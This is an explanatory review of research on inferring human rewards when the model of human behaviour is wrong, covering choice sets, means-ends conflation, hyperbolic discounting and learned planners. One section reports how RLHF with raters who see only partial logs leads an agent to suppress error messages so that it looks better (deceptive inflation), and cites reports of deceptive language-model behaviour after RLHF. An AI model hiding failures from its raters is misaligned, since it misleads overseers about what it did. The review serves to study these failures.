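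The near-indifferent tea drinker in the last row also satisfies both sides' theorems. Suppose a slight habit of reaching for the coffee lowers her rate of choosing tea from 50.025% to 49.975%. The divergence is 0.0000005. With θ as the difference in reward between the drinks, c is about 0.25 near zero, so the positive theorem guarantees an error in θ of at most about 0.002. The learner infers −0.001 instead of 0.001, an error of 0.002. Hong and colleagues would count this as a success because a tiny error in the model has caused a tiny error in the reward, but the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is the largest possible.

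The Euclidean distance limits harm in absolute terms. If every inferred reward is within e of the true one, a machine that relies on them misjudges each option in a one-off choice by at most e, and so loses at most 2e. Over a long sequence of choices with a discount rate of 0.98, it loses at most 100e. The STARC distance limits the loss only as a share of what is at stake, so the same distance can correspond to a disaster or a slightly disappointing drink. A machine that has to weigh one person's wants against another's, or against the cost of a taxi, needs information about how much is at stake as well as how the options rank.

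But the absolute scale is only as reliable as the model's noise level. Suppose tea is worth 1 more than coffee to someone who decides almost at random, with a β of 0.001. A learner that assumes β = 1 will conclude that she hardly cares. By the STARC distance, the learner has made no error. By Hong and colleagues' measures, the inferred difference is off by almost 1, and the human model was already wrong, because it predicts that someone with her preference chooses tea 73% of the time, a divergence of 0.12. So the two sides disagree about whether a wrong β is an error.

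We can also measure errors by how much value is lost because of them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a demonstrator whose noise level differs from the one the learner assumes. This demonstrator behaves exactly as the learner's model predicts for someone with the same rewards multiplied by a constant, the true inverse temperature divided by the assumed one. The demonstrator's behaviour then falls short of what the learner's model defines as best by an amount that grows at most with the square of the mismatch. Doubling the mismatch from 10% to 20% quadruples the upper bound on this shortfall, so a small error of this kind loses little value. The analysis covers only demonstrators who act as if they had a slightly different reward function, and the same one in every environment, which excludes many biases.

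### Whether the results conflict

The choice of distance explains only part of the difference. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. This assumption excludes the ordinary reward ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount rates depends on.

The ambiguity can prevent the positive theorem from applying. In the walk to work, a learner that assumed a discount rate of 0.99 could not detect the addition of 990 for entering the bakery and −1,000 for leaving it. Its expected loss is the same with and without the addition, so the loss is flat in that direction, c is zero, and the theorem guarantees nothing. If the learner's parameters don't allow such additions, as when the only unknown is the reward for a goal, the loss can be curved in every direction and the theorem can apply. Skalse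 and Abate's theorem on discount rates covers all reward functions, whereas the positive theorem requires a set narrow enough for the data to single one out.

A learner could also try to get the curvature by adding a penalty for large rewards to its loss. The loss then has a single minimum however many parameters there are. But the penalty pulls the estimate towards zero even when the human model is perfect, and if the data contain no information about some part of θ, the learner sets that part to zero whatever its true value. With the penalty, the proof gives an error bound that includes the size of the true rewards, so it no longer guarantees that the error vanishes as the human model improves.

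Skalse and Abate's remaining objection is that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition, and that Hong and colleagues explicitly leave open whether to expect it in typical circumstances. The objection seems right, and the failure on a 3-by-3 grid makes the question more pressing. An engineer can sometimes check the condition for a particular model with a few parameters, but nobody has shown that c is positive, let alone large enough to give a useful bound, for a model with enough parameters to describe what a person cares about.

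Skalse and Abate have proved that no guarantee exists when any reward function is possible, but their proof doesn't show how often a learner with sensible restrictions on the reward function would go badly wrong. Hong and colleagues have proved that a guarantee exists when the restrictions are tight enough, and have observed the improvement it predicts in a few small environments. To decide whether to be optimistic or pessimistic about learning from real people, someone would have to describe a set of reward functions that is broad enough to include what people want and narrow enough for a learner to tell its members apart by observing people's behaviour.

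## Wrong assumptions about people who give feedback

Developers of current AI systems learn what people want mostly by asking them to compare, correct or rate outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the answers. They then train the system to produce outputs that score highly under this function.

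A learner needs a human model to interpret feedback, just as it needs one to interpret actions such as a walk to work. RLHF normally applies the Boltzmann-rational model to the total rewards of the two behaviours being compared. This relies on three assumptions, any of which can be false: that the learner has correctly identified the options the person was choosing between, that she judges each option only by the rewards it contains, and that she knows what happened in it.

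### Options the person did not have

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed treating every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the set is the two options on the screen. For a correction or a demonstration, it is everything the person could have done instead, which the learner has to guess. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when that guess is wrong. In its opening example, a shop sells a cheap pack of peanuts and an expensive one with fewer peanuts but flashy packaging. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A learner that assumes she considered both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

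Repeated observation makes this worse. Suppose the learner uses β = 1 and starts with two equally likely hypotheses. The true one is that the cheap pack is worth 1 more to her than the flashy one, and the false one is that it is worth 1 less. After she buys the flashy pack once, the learner gives the false hypothesis a probability of 73%. After ten purchases, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1. A learner that knew she had seen only one pack would learn nothing from the purchases.

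The learner's list of options is wrong by only one pack, but the resulting prediction error is large. Its human model predicts that someone with her wants would buy the flashy pack 27% of the time, and she buys it every time. The KL divergence between her behaviour and the prediction is log(1/0.27), or about 1.3, compared with 0.014 when the model of the walk to work was wrong by seven percentage points.

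Freedman and colleagues sort these errors into five classes, by how the learner's set overlaps with the person's and by whether the person had access to the best option in either set. They leave out cases where the person picks something the learner thought impossible, because the learner would notice the error and could switch to a safe policy.

In the tests of each class, simulated people demonstrated paths to a goal across grids containing lava. The learner did not know how the person felt about lava or about how long a path took. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a learner that knows the person's real options, so it can be negative.

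| Learner's set compared with the person's | Who had the best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, and contained in it | Both | 0.04 |
| Larger, and containing it | Both | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Both | −0.001 |
| Larger, and containing it | Only the learner's set | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | Only the learner's set | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the error often made no difference to how well the learner's path served the person. The mean was 2.06, largely because of a few very bad runs. The worst of the 24 runs had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for about half of the mean.

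The figures of 0.04 and −0.04 are equal and opposite because swapping the person's set with the learner's turns any loss into an equal gain, as long as she would make the same choice from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

The disasters occur when the person picks the best of several bad options and the learner wrongly assumes that all her other options were better. In one run, the simulated person had only two paths to choose from, both long and full of lava, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The learner assumed she could also have taken other paths, all of them shorter and with less lava. It therefore inferred that she wanted to spend as long as possible in as much lava as possible, the opposite of the truth.

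If the learner's set had also contained the path she rejected, her choice would have been some evidence that she disliked lava. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large set. This doesn't help in the peanut example, where the learner's set already contained everything the shopper could choose. She had only one option, so there was no rejected option to count as evidence against the wrong conclusion. A larger set is also more likely to include good options that the person never noticed.

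In another experiment, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the end. The learner's set of options for her also included a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The regret was 0.67, which Freedman and colleagues describe as an outsized effect of "a small incorrect assumption". They don't measure how small the error was. As with the peanuts, the sets differed by one option, but someone with her wants would probably have chosen that option.

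These experiments used only demonstrations and mostly random sets. In an RLHF comparison, the learner knows which two outputs the person saw, so this error matters less there than the other two.

### Means mistaken for ends

Suppose a person chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this example to distinguish terminal goals, which people value for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they value for what they lead to. If she eats vegetables for her health but an assistant assumes she likes the taste, it will cook more of them when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

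Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show that this error can produce the worst possible behaviour, even though the machine values the same means as the person. A common state has a reward of 0, an instrumental goal has a reward of −1, and a terminal goal has a large reward M. The agent can reach the terminal goal only through the instrumental one. It then returns to the common state, where it usually has to wait a long time for another chance.

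A holiday fits this structure. Suppose an ordinary week is worth 0 to someone, a week of packing −1 and a week of holiday 20. In any ordinary week, she has a 1 in 15 chance of being able to start packing. Once she has packed for a week, she can leave or spend another week packing. If she always leaves, each cycle lasts 17 weeks on average, with 15 ordinary weeks, one of packing and one of holiday. This gives her 19/17, or about 1.12, a week, which is the best she can do. The worst policy is to start packing and never leave, which gives her −1 a week.

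Packing has a negative reward but a high value, because a holiday comes next. If she acts as well as possible from then on, being about to pack is worth 16.8 more to her than starting an ordinary week, and being about to start the holiday is worth 18.9 more. Marklund and colleagues say a learned reward function conflates reward and value if it is a weighted average of the two, apart from scale and an added constant. The weight on value is the degree of conflation.

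With a degree of 15%, the learned reward for a week of packing is

0.85 × (−1) + 0.15 × 16.8 = 1.7

The same calculation gives 19.8 for a week of holiday and 0 for an ordinary week. Packing for ever then yields 1.7 a week, and going on holidays yields 1.3. A machine that maximises the learned reward will therefore pack for ever, which is the worst available policy by her true rewards. In an extended version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues derive a condition for this result, which these numbers meet at any degree of conflation above about 13%. If the holiday were worth 1,000 and the chance to pack came once in 1,000 weeks, just over 0.2% would be enough. They prove that, however slight the conflation, the machine will choose the worst policy if the terminal reward is large enough and the chance to pursue it is rare enough.

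Marklund and colleagues also describe how RLHF could produce such a reward function. Suppose a rater judges a clip of behaviour by the rewards in it plus the value of the state it ends in, while the learner assumes that she counts only the rewards. If each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state, the clips differ only in where they end. The rater prefers the ending with the higher value, and the learner attributes her preference to a higher reward. They prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function apart from a constant. In the holiday example, the machine then packs for ever if the holiday is worth more than about 1.08.

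This result depends on a large error in the human model. With β = 1, the learner's model predicts that someone with these rewards would prefer a clip ending in packing to one ending in an ordinary week 27% of the time, but the rater would almost always prefer it. Marklund and colleagues say that longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value, but they don't calculate how much conflation would remain.

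A reward function that reflects future prospects isn't necessarily harmful. Knox and colleagues (2024) studied learned rewards that match the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. In the holiday example, leaving after a week of packing has an advantage of 0 and packing for another week has one of −2.1, so a machine with this reward would leave. The advantage is essentially the true reward after potential shaping with the value function as the potential, so the bonuses for reaching valuable states cancel out. If the reward is the value itself, the machine collects the bonus again every week. Even so, Knox and colleagues found that machines trained on rewards that only approximated the advantage did badly in several simulated tasks.

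The closest evidence from a trained system comes from Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues (2018). In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because it could keep collecting the high learned reward.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. An AI that had learned to value short periods of resistance for their own sake might produce them indefinitely and never cure the patient, since a cured patient would stop coming. They accept that the AI's provider would notice and correct this, but another instrumental goal might then cause the same problem. They acknowledge that their theorem on slight conflation covers only the three-state example,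 and that learned rewards in practice are unlikely to be exact weighted averages of reward and value.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

People who rate an AI agent's work often see only its report or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees partial observations, forms a belief about what happened, and makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on the reward she expects under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes she knows everything that happened.

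In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install another package, CUDA. The drivers are worth 1 to the rater, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure subtracts 6, because the rater minds it more than an open one. If the log shows the drivers but doesn't mention CUDA, she cannot tell whether the agent never tried to install it, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5.

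The table gives each policy's average total in two situations. In the first, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time, and the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure. In the second, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time, and she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 90%.

| After the drivers, the agent | True total (50% success) | Total as it looks to the rater | True total (10% success) | Total as it looks to the rater |
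|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| installs CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| installs CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Standard RLHF favours the policy that looks best to the rater. With the less suspicious rater, the agent suppresses errors, although an open installation would serve her better, and it would do so unless her suspicion of a silent log were above 83%. With the more suspicious rater, the agent should stop, but it attempts an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to her than silence.

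Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, in which the agent looks better than the truly best policy would and the rater overestimates it by more. They call the second overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. They prove that if what happened fully determines the rater's observations, any policy that looks best without being best shows at least one of these failures, compared with a best policy that doesn't look best. A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus the rater's average overestimate minus her average underestimate, so a policy that looks better while being worse must have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate.

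The learner's error in this example cannot be small for every course of events. Stopping and hiding a failure produce the same log, so the rater must judge them alike, although they differ by 6. Her overestimate of the hidden failure and her underestimate of the agent that stopped therefore always add up to 6. The learner's assumption that she can tell the two apart is a structural mistake, which adjusting β or her suspicion would not remove.

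A learner with a correct model of what the rater believes after each log can do better than standard RLHF. In four simulated cases, including the two in the table, this learner learned the best policy in three, while standard RLHF never did.

The remaining failure, at a success rate of 50% and a suspicion of 50%, was due to an ambiguity that the correct belief model does not remove. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The rater's choices therefore reveal only the average of her rewards for these two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks they are equally likely, a learner could add 100 to the reward for success with suppressed errors, subtract 100 from the reward for open success, and predict the same feedback. An agent trained on that reward function would suppress errors.

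Lang and colleagues prove that the ambiguity always takes this form. With a correct model of the rater and unlimited comparisons, the learner can determine the total reward for every course of events except for an added constant and any change that leaves the rater's expected total the same for every set of observations. This is ordinary reward ambiguity, because the human model is right, but unlike the ambiguity in the walk to work, it can change which policy is best. The correct model can even lead to worse results than the wrong one. Suppose two equally good actions look identical to the rater, and a third is better. Standard RLHF correctly picks the third. A learner with the correct model could rate one of the identical-looking actions far above the third and lower the other to compensate, without contradicting any feedback.

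In some cases no such ambiguity remains, and Lang and colleagues show that small errors in the learner's belief model then have a limited effect. If the model is wrong by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, the error in the inferred totals is at most ρ times a constant. The constant depends on the size of the true totals and on how well the rater's beliefs distinguish different courses of events.

Suppose one outcome is worth 3 more to a rater than another, but she sees only a noisy signal that makes her two-thirds sure which one occurred. Her expected totals for the two signals then differ by (2/3 − 1/3) × 3 = 1. A learner that models her as 70% sure divides this by 0.7 − 0.3 and infers a difference of 2.5, somewhat below the true 3.

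The result is much weaker when the signal gives her almost no information. If she is 51% sure, her expected totals differ by 0.06. A learner that models her as 52% sure infers a difference of 1.5, half the true one. A learner that models her as 49% sure infers −3, reversing her preference. The theorem covers neither case, because it applies only to belief errors that are small relative to the information the signal gives her. At exactly 50%, the signal would give her no information, and no belief model could recover the difference.

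To use any of this, a learner also needs to know what raters believe. Lang and colleagues note that beliefs differ from person to person, and that people in a complex environment have beliefs about a few features that matter to them, not about everything that happened. Their own tests used simulated raters and tasks with a handful of states. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024) and Denison and colleagues (2024), who report deceptive behaviour in language models after RLHF with raters who had limited information or time. These findings support the concern about partial observation, but they don't show that a slight error in a model of the raters would have been enough to cause the behaviour.

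### Which of these errors are small

Only the theorem on slight conflation shows that a small error can have severe consequences, and that error is in the reward function. In the holiday example, 15% conflation raises the learned reward for packing from −1 to 1.7 and hardly affects the others. Yet this makes packing for ever look 2.7 a week better than it is, which is more than the 2.1 gap between the best and worst policies. The error would not be small when measured by the STARC distance.

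Whether a small error in the human model could cause such a change depends on how noisy the rater is. Even when 0.2% conflation is enough, the learned reward for packing has to rise from −1 to about 1. With β = 1, a rater whose choices produced this change would prefer packing to an ordinary week 73% of the time. The learner's model predicts 27% from her true rewards, so the error is large. With β = 0.001, the two figures would be 50.025% and 49.975%, so a tiny bias in her choices could be enough, and the example would show small-error sensitivity in the full sense.

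The choice-set errors are small only when measured by the number of missing options. In the worst cases, they make the human model's predictions badly wrong. Standard RLHF with partially informed raters makes a structural error because it assumes that raters can distinguish events that look the same to them. Lang and colleagues' theorem shows that when a learner does model raters' beliefs and the feedback leaves no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the belief model cause only proportionate errors in the inferred rewards, which is the opposite of small-error sensitivity.

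## Learning the human model from data instead of assuming it

A developer who suspects that a human model is wrong can try to learn a better one from data. Behaviour alone is not enough, because any reward function can fit any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted. Methods that learn the human model therefore need a starting assumption, and they differ mainly in what that assumption is.

### What a correct model is worth

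Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a learner gains from the right human model and loses from a wrong one. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, each of which changes one part of the calculation of Q\*. For example, a myopic person plans only a few steps ahead, and an optimist overestimates the probability of good outcomes. The learner observed a person's behaviour and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Its score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better.

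In one test, a simulated driver wanted to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The learner was given all of her preferences except how much she cared about keeping up her speed. That preference had four possible values, and before watching her drive, the learner gave each a probability of 25%, which is a log loss of 1.386. The table gives the log loss after watching and the corresponding probability of the true value.

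| Steps the driver planned ahead | Log loss | Probability of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The learner was given each driver's planning horizon, but it learned almost nothing about what the most far-sighted driver wanted, because she merged in much the same way regardless. The short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, so their behaviour revealed something about what they wanted. Chan and colleagues found similar gains on a 5-by-5 grid of slippery ice and in 20 randomly generated environments. In the random environments, seven of the eight irrationalities, at their most helpful strength, allowed better inferences than perfect planning did.

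These gains require the learner to model the bias. When Chan and colleagues made the learner treat irrational people as Boltzmann-rational, the harm was much larger than any difference between biases. The learner could even do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour.

The ice grid shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a reward of 1 nearby and a reward of 4 far away, and a person who sees only four steps ahead walks to the near one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 10 calculates that, ignoring slips and discounting, someone with these rewards would choose the near one with probability about e⁻³⁰, or one in ten trillion. It therefore almost rules out the true reward function. With no data, it would have given that function a probability of 4%, since there were 25 candidates.

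A learner that models her as myopic avoids this mistake even if it is wrong about how far ahead she can see. It allows that she may never have noticed the far reward, so it doesn't treat her walk as strong evidence about that reward. In many of the tests, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice, and so did a learner that modeled a short planning horizon as steep discounting.

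As in Hong and colleagues' experiments, these smaller errors may have done limited harm because the learner had few reward functions to consider. In the random environments, only three of the ten states had unknown rewards, with four possible values each.

The good results assume that the learner is told what type of irrationality the person has. Chan and colleagues could provide this information because they simulated the people. They point out that with real people, experimenters would have no independent access to the true rewards and would need a human model to infer them. They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which would make their behavior match the robot's human model.

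### Inferring wants and biases together

If nobody can tell the learner which bias a person has, it can treat the bias as another unknown. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. In its model, a reward d steps away is worth 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures the person's impatience. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so the person would rather have $100 today. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days (worth about $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (about $3.23), and will switch to preferring the $100 when day 30 comes.

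Evans and colleagues call someone who discounts like this naive if she doesn't foresee her own changes of mind and sophisticated if she does. In their main example, a woman walking to lunch passes up the nearest donut shop and heads for a vegetarian café, but stops at a second donut shop on the way. Perfect planning can't explain this, because she would have gone to the nearest shop if she preferred donuts and carried on if she preferred the café.

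A naive planner can explain it. Suppose a donut is worth 5 to her and the café 10, with k = 1. The nearest donut shop is 3 steps away, the second one 4 and the café 6. When she sets out, the café's discounted value is 10/7 = 1.43 and the nearest donut's is 5/4 = 1.25, so she heads for the café. At the door of the second donut shop, a donut is worth its full 5, while the café, 2 steps further on, is worth 10/3 = 3.33, so she goes in. If the donut's value, the distances and k stay the same, the café must be worth between 8.75 and 15 to her. Below that range she would have gone to the nearest donut shop, and above it she would have walked past the second. We can therefore infer from a single walk that she prefers the café, even though she ate a donut instead.

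Evans and colleagues did not build the assumption that she was naive into their learner. Its hypotheses covered agents with different rewards, beliefs about which places were open, discount rates k and noise levels, and agents that were naive, sophisticated or free of hyperbolic discounting. Each numerical parameter had a uniform prior over a bounded range. From the walk, the learner inferred that she was either naive or extremely noisy.

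In another test, the learner saw a woman choose the donut shop twice and the café once. It gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, whereas a model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred donuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% of them inferred that she preferred the café. This is weak support, because the 95% margin of error for a sample of that size is about 14 percentage points. The paper gives 7, which is about one standard error. Better evidence comes from a test in which 120 people rated explanations for single walks. The highest-rated explanation was that the woman gave in to temptation or, when she had taken a detour, that she was avoiding it.

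Joint inference is possible here because the list of planners is short and all of them pursue what the person wants. The noise level can make her choices random but never worse than random. No planner on the list would take her to the café because she hated it, so the learner never has to consider the reverse of her true rewards. The biases also have few parameters, and these stay the same from one walk to the next, so the learner can't explain Monday's lunch by temptation and Tuesday's identical lunch by perfect self-control.

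People change, however. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on learning people's suboptimality, including that of Evans and colleagues, assumes a fixed policy. A woman who gives in to the donut shop once may anticipate the temptation next time, and so change from a naive planner to a sophisticated one between two observations.

The learner can also go wrong if the person's actual bias is missing from the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who underestimates how long it takes to write a paper. The student starts a month before the deadline, expecting to need two weeks, and still misses it. A learner that can only explain the behaviour by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant that believed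 this might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

### The plus-or-minus chooser

A longer list of biases makes such mistakes less likely, but adding even one perverse planner can make the rewards unidentifiable. Suppose a man chooses between two radio stations, A and B, and his probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (value of A − value of B)))

where s is either +1 or −1. With s = +1 he is an ordinary Boltzmann-rational chooser with β = 1. With s = −1 he is equally systematic but favours whichever station he likes less.

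He chooses A 73% of the time, so s × (value of A − value of B) is 1. Either s is +1 and he values A more than B by 1, or s is −1 and he values A less than B by 1. Both explanations predict exactly 73%, so watching him for longer won't show which is right.

The learner can work out the sign from one task in which it already knows what the man wants. In a podcast interview with Shah, Filan (2020) mentions a method from economics experiments that would work here, paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who wants to win. Suppose the man often chooses between two tickets and one, and each ticket is worth 1 to him. He takes two tickets 73% of the time if s is +1, and 27% of the time if s is −1. Each time he takes two, the odds in favour of +1 rise by a factor of 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each time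 he takes one, they fall by the same factor. If he takes two tickets in seven choices out of ten, the odds are about 55 to 1 that s is +1. The learner can then return to the radio example and conclude that the man likes station A.

We could also use the tickets to find the size of s if it could be any number. If he took two tickets 88% of the time, s would be 2, and his choosing station A 73% of the time would mean he preferred it by only half a ticket.

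All this relies on s being the same in both tasks. A planner that uses +1 for lottery tickets and −1 for radio stations would produce the same choices if the man disliked station A. The −1 could have an ordinary cause. If someone has swapped the labels on his radio's buttons, he will press A when he wants B, even though he handles lottery tickets correctly. Observing more of his choices in either task won't reveal the swap.

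### Training a neural planner

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner without any list of biases. They used a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate value iteration, the standard algorithm for computing optimal policies. It takes an environment and a reward function and outputs a policy. Training can change its weights, so it can learn to plan in a biased way. If the planner is held fixed, the same kind of training can adjust the reward function until the network's policy matches a person's behaviour.

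Shah and his coauthors assumed that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They built this in by using one network for all the environments and penalising large weights to keep the network simple. Shah told Filan that he could not formally define "the same", because a planner that treats every environment differently is technically still a single planner. In his view, the method really assumes that some reasonably simple planner covers all the environments. This is a strong assumption for real people, who are likely to have different biases in different tasks.

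Planning in the same way everywhere is not enough, because someone could also minimise the reverse of her rewards everywhere. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two additional assumptions:

1. The learner knows the rewards in some tasks. It trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then froze it and used it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 other policies. This is the method of the lottery tickets.
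2. The person is close to optimal. The learner first trained the network to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal policies. It then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies whose rewards it did not know.

The plus-or-minus chooser shows why a near-optimal start can determine the sign. If s can take any value and the learner starts it at +1, small adjustments can't easily bring it to −1, because s would have to pass through 0. There the model predicts that the man chooses station A 50% of the time, which is a worse fit to the observed 73%.

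Shah and colleagues tested both methods on randomly generated 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. The simulated people were optimal, myopic, overconfident or underconfident about their moves succeeding, or naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Each type also had a noisy version that made Boltzmann choices. For comparison, the same network learned to imitate either optimal or Boltzmann-rational people, then inferred rewards as if everyone it observed chose that way. The table's last column shows a learner that assumed near-optimal choice and used an exact planning algorithm instead of the network. Each figure is the percentage of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner earned using the inferred rewards.

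| Simulated person | Network, assumed optimal | Network, assumed Boltzmann | Learned from known rewards | Learned from near-optimal start | Exact planner, assumed near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
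| Boltzmann-rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive discounter, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |

On average, both ways of learning the planner did better than assuming one, mostly because they avoided severe errors such as treating a noisy person as optimal. For people without noise, assuming optimality worked about as well as learning. Shah suggests in the interview that this was because a learner could do well in these grids mostly by identifying the best square, and most of the biased people still went to it.

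Knowing 7,000 reward functions improved the average by only three percentage points over the near-optimal start. Shah had expected a much larger gain, because known rewards provide direct evidence about the biases. But the simulated people were mostly close to optimal, so the near-optimal start was close to the truth. Filan objected in the interview that the strength of the near-optimality assumption depends on incidental choices, such as how long training lasts. Shah agreed that a penalty for moving away from the optimal planner would be easier to control.

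Planner-reward unidentifiability appeared in an actual learning system when Shah and colleagues left out the near-optimal start and trained the planner and the rewards together from scratch. The inferred rewards earned just 2.6% of the maximum, yet the planner and rewards together were the best at predicting behaviour. After the experimenters moved the walls, this pair predicted 72% of the optimal person's actions correctly, compared with 64% for the pair trained from a near-optimal start. It was also the most accurate for all the other people without noise. A developer who chose between these methods by how well they predicted behaviour would have picked the one whose rewards were almost useless.

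The paper concludes that learning the planner can beat a wrong assumption, but that the network's planning errors hurt performance far more than this helps. It recommends a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known human biases. The table supports the conclusion about planning errors for people without noise, since the exact planner did better than both learned planners for every such person, even when its assumption about the person was wrong. For most of the noisy people it did much worse, and its average over all twelve people was below that of either learned planner. It failed there because it assumed near-optimal choices, and the comparison included no exact planner that accounted for noise.

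By 2020, Shah had become sceptical of the project's original purpose, telling Filan that he was "not at all convinced" that the method would matter for aligning very capable AI systems. He expected a helpful system to learn what people want mainly by reading, asking questions and checking its plans with them. He thought inferring goals from watching people would be much less than a fifth of the work, though the system would still have to allow for human biases at some point.

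### Attempts since 2025

Newer methods have largely removed the network's planning errors as an obstacle. *Supervised Reward Inference* presents a method that trains a network to predict the reward function directly from behaviour, without learning a planner. The training examples pair behaviour with known rewards. On Shah and colleagues' grids, with 5,000 training pairs, the method came close to the maximum reward for every kind of simulated person. It did at least as well as their method with known rewards in every condition.

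The researchers also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target or pick up an object and place it. Some demonstrations were systematically wrong. In the most extreme, the arm reached for the mirror image of the target, much as the chooser with s = −1 picks the station he likes less. The learner still inferred nearly optimal behaviour, because it had seen enough demonstrations with known targets to learn the reversal. It also inferred the pick-and-place task from gestures in which the arm moved towards the goal without picking anything up. On a scale where 0 means no progress towards the goal and 1 means reaching it, a robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards.

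The method requires the behaviour in training and in use to come from the same distribution. A learner trained only on mirrored demonstrations would send the arm to the wrong side if someone then pointed straight at the target. The method also needs known rewards for a wide range of situations. When the training data left gaps, the learner sometimes inferred rewards that a robot could exploit without doing the task. All the rewards in these experiments came from a simulator, which could not supply a real person's rewards.

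Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to judge which human feedback is unreliable. Standard RLHF applies the same β to every comparison. In their method, the language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a given choice, and the comparison then gets its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

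θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, β is 0.98 for a choice with a D of 10% and 0.02 for one with a D of 90%. At the start of training, when all answers have equal rewards, each choice's influence is proportional to its β, so one apparently unbiased choice outweighs three apparently biased ones combined by about 18 to 1.

To test this, Horter and colleagues took questions designed to elicit cognitive biases and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with the adjusted β chose the unbiased answer more often than one trained in the standard way.

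For some biases, the judge tended to identify the unbiased answer as the biased one. The researchers corrected this with 20 annotated examples of each bias, which showed when to reverse the judge's verdicts. These examples serve the same purpose as the lottery tickets in the case of the plus-or-minus chooser. The researchers also set θ and k using questions with known answers. The method therefore assumes that someone already knows which answers are mistakes. That is reasonable for questions about probability, but there is no answer key for whether a person who skips the gym is making a mistake.

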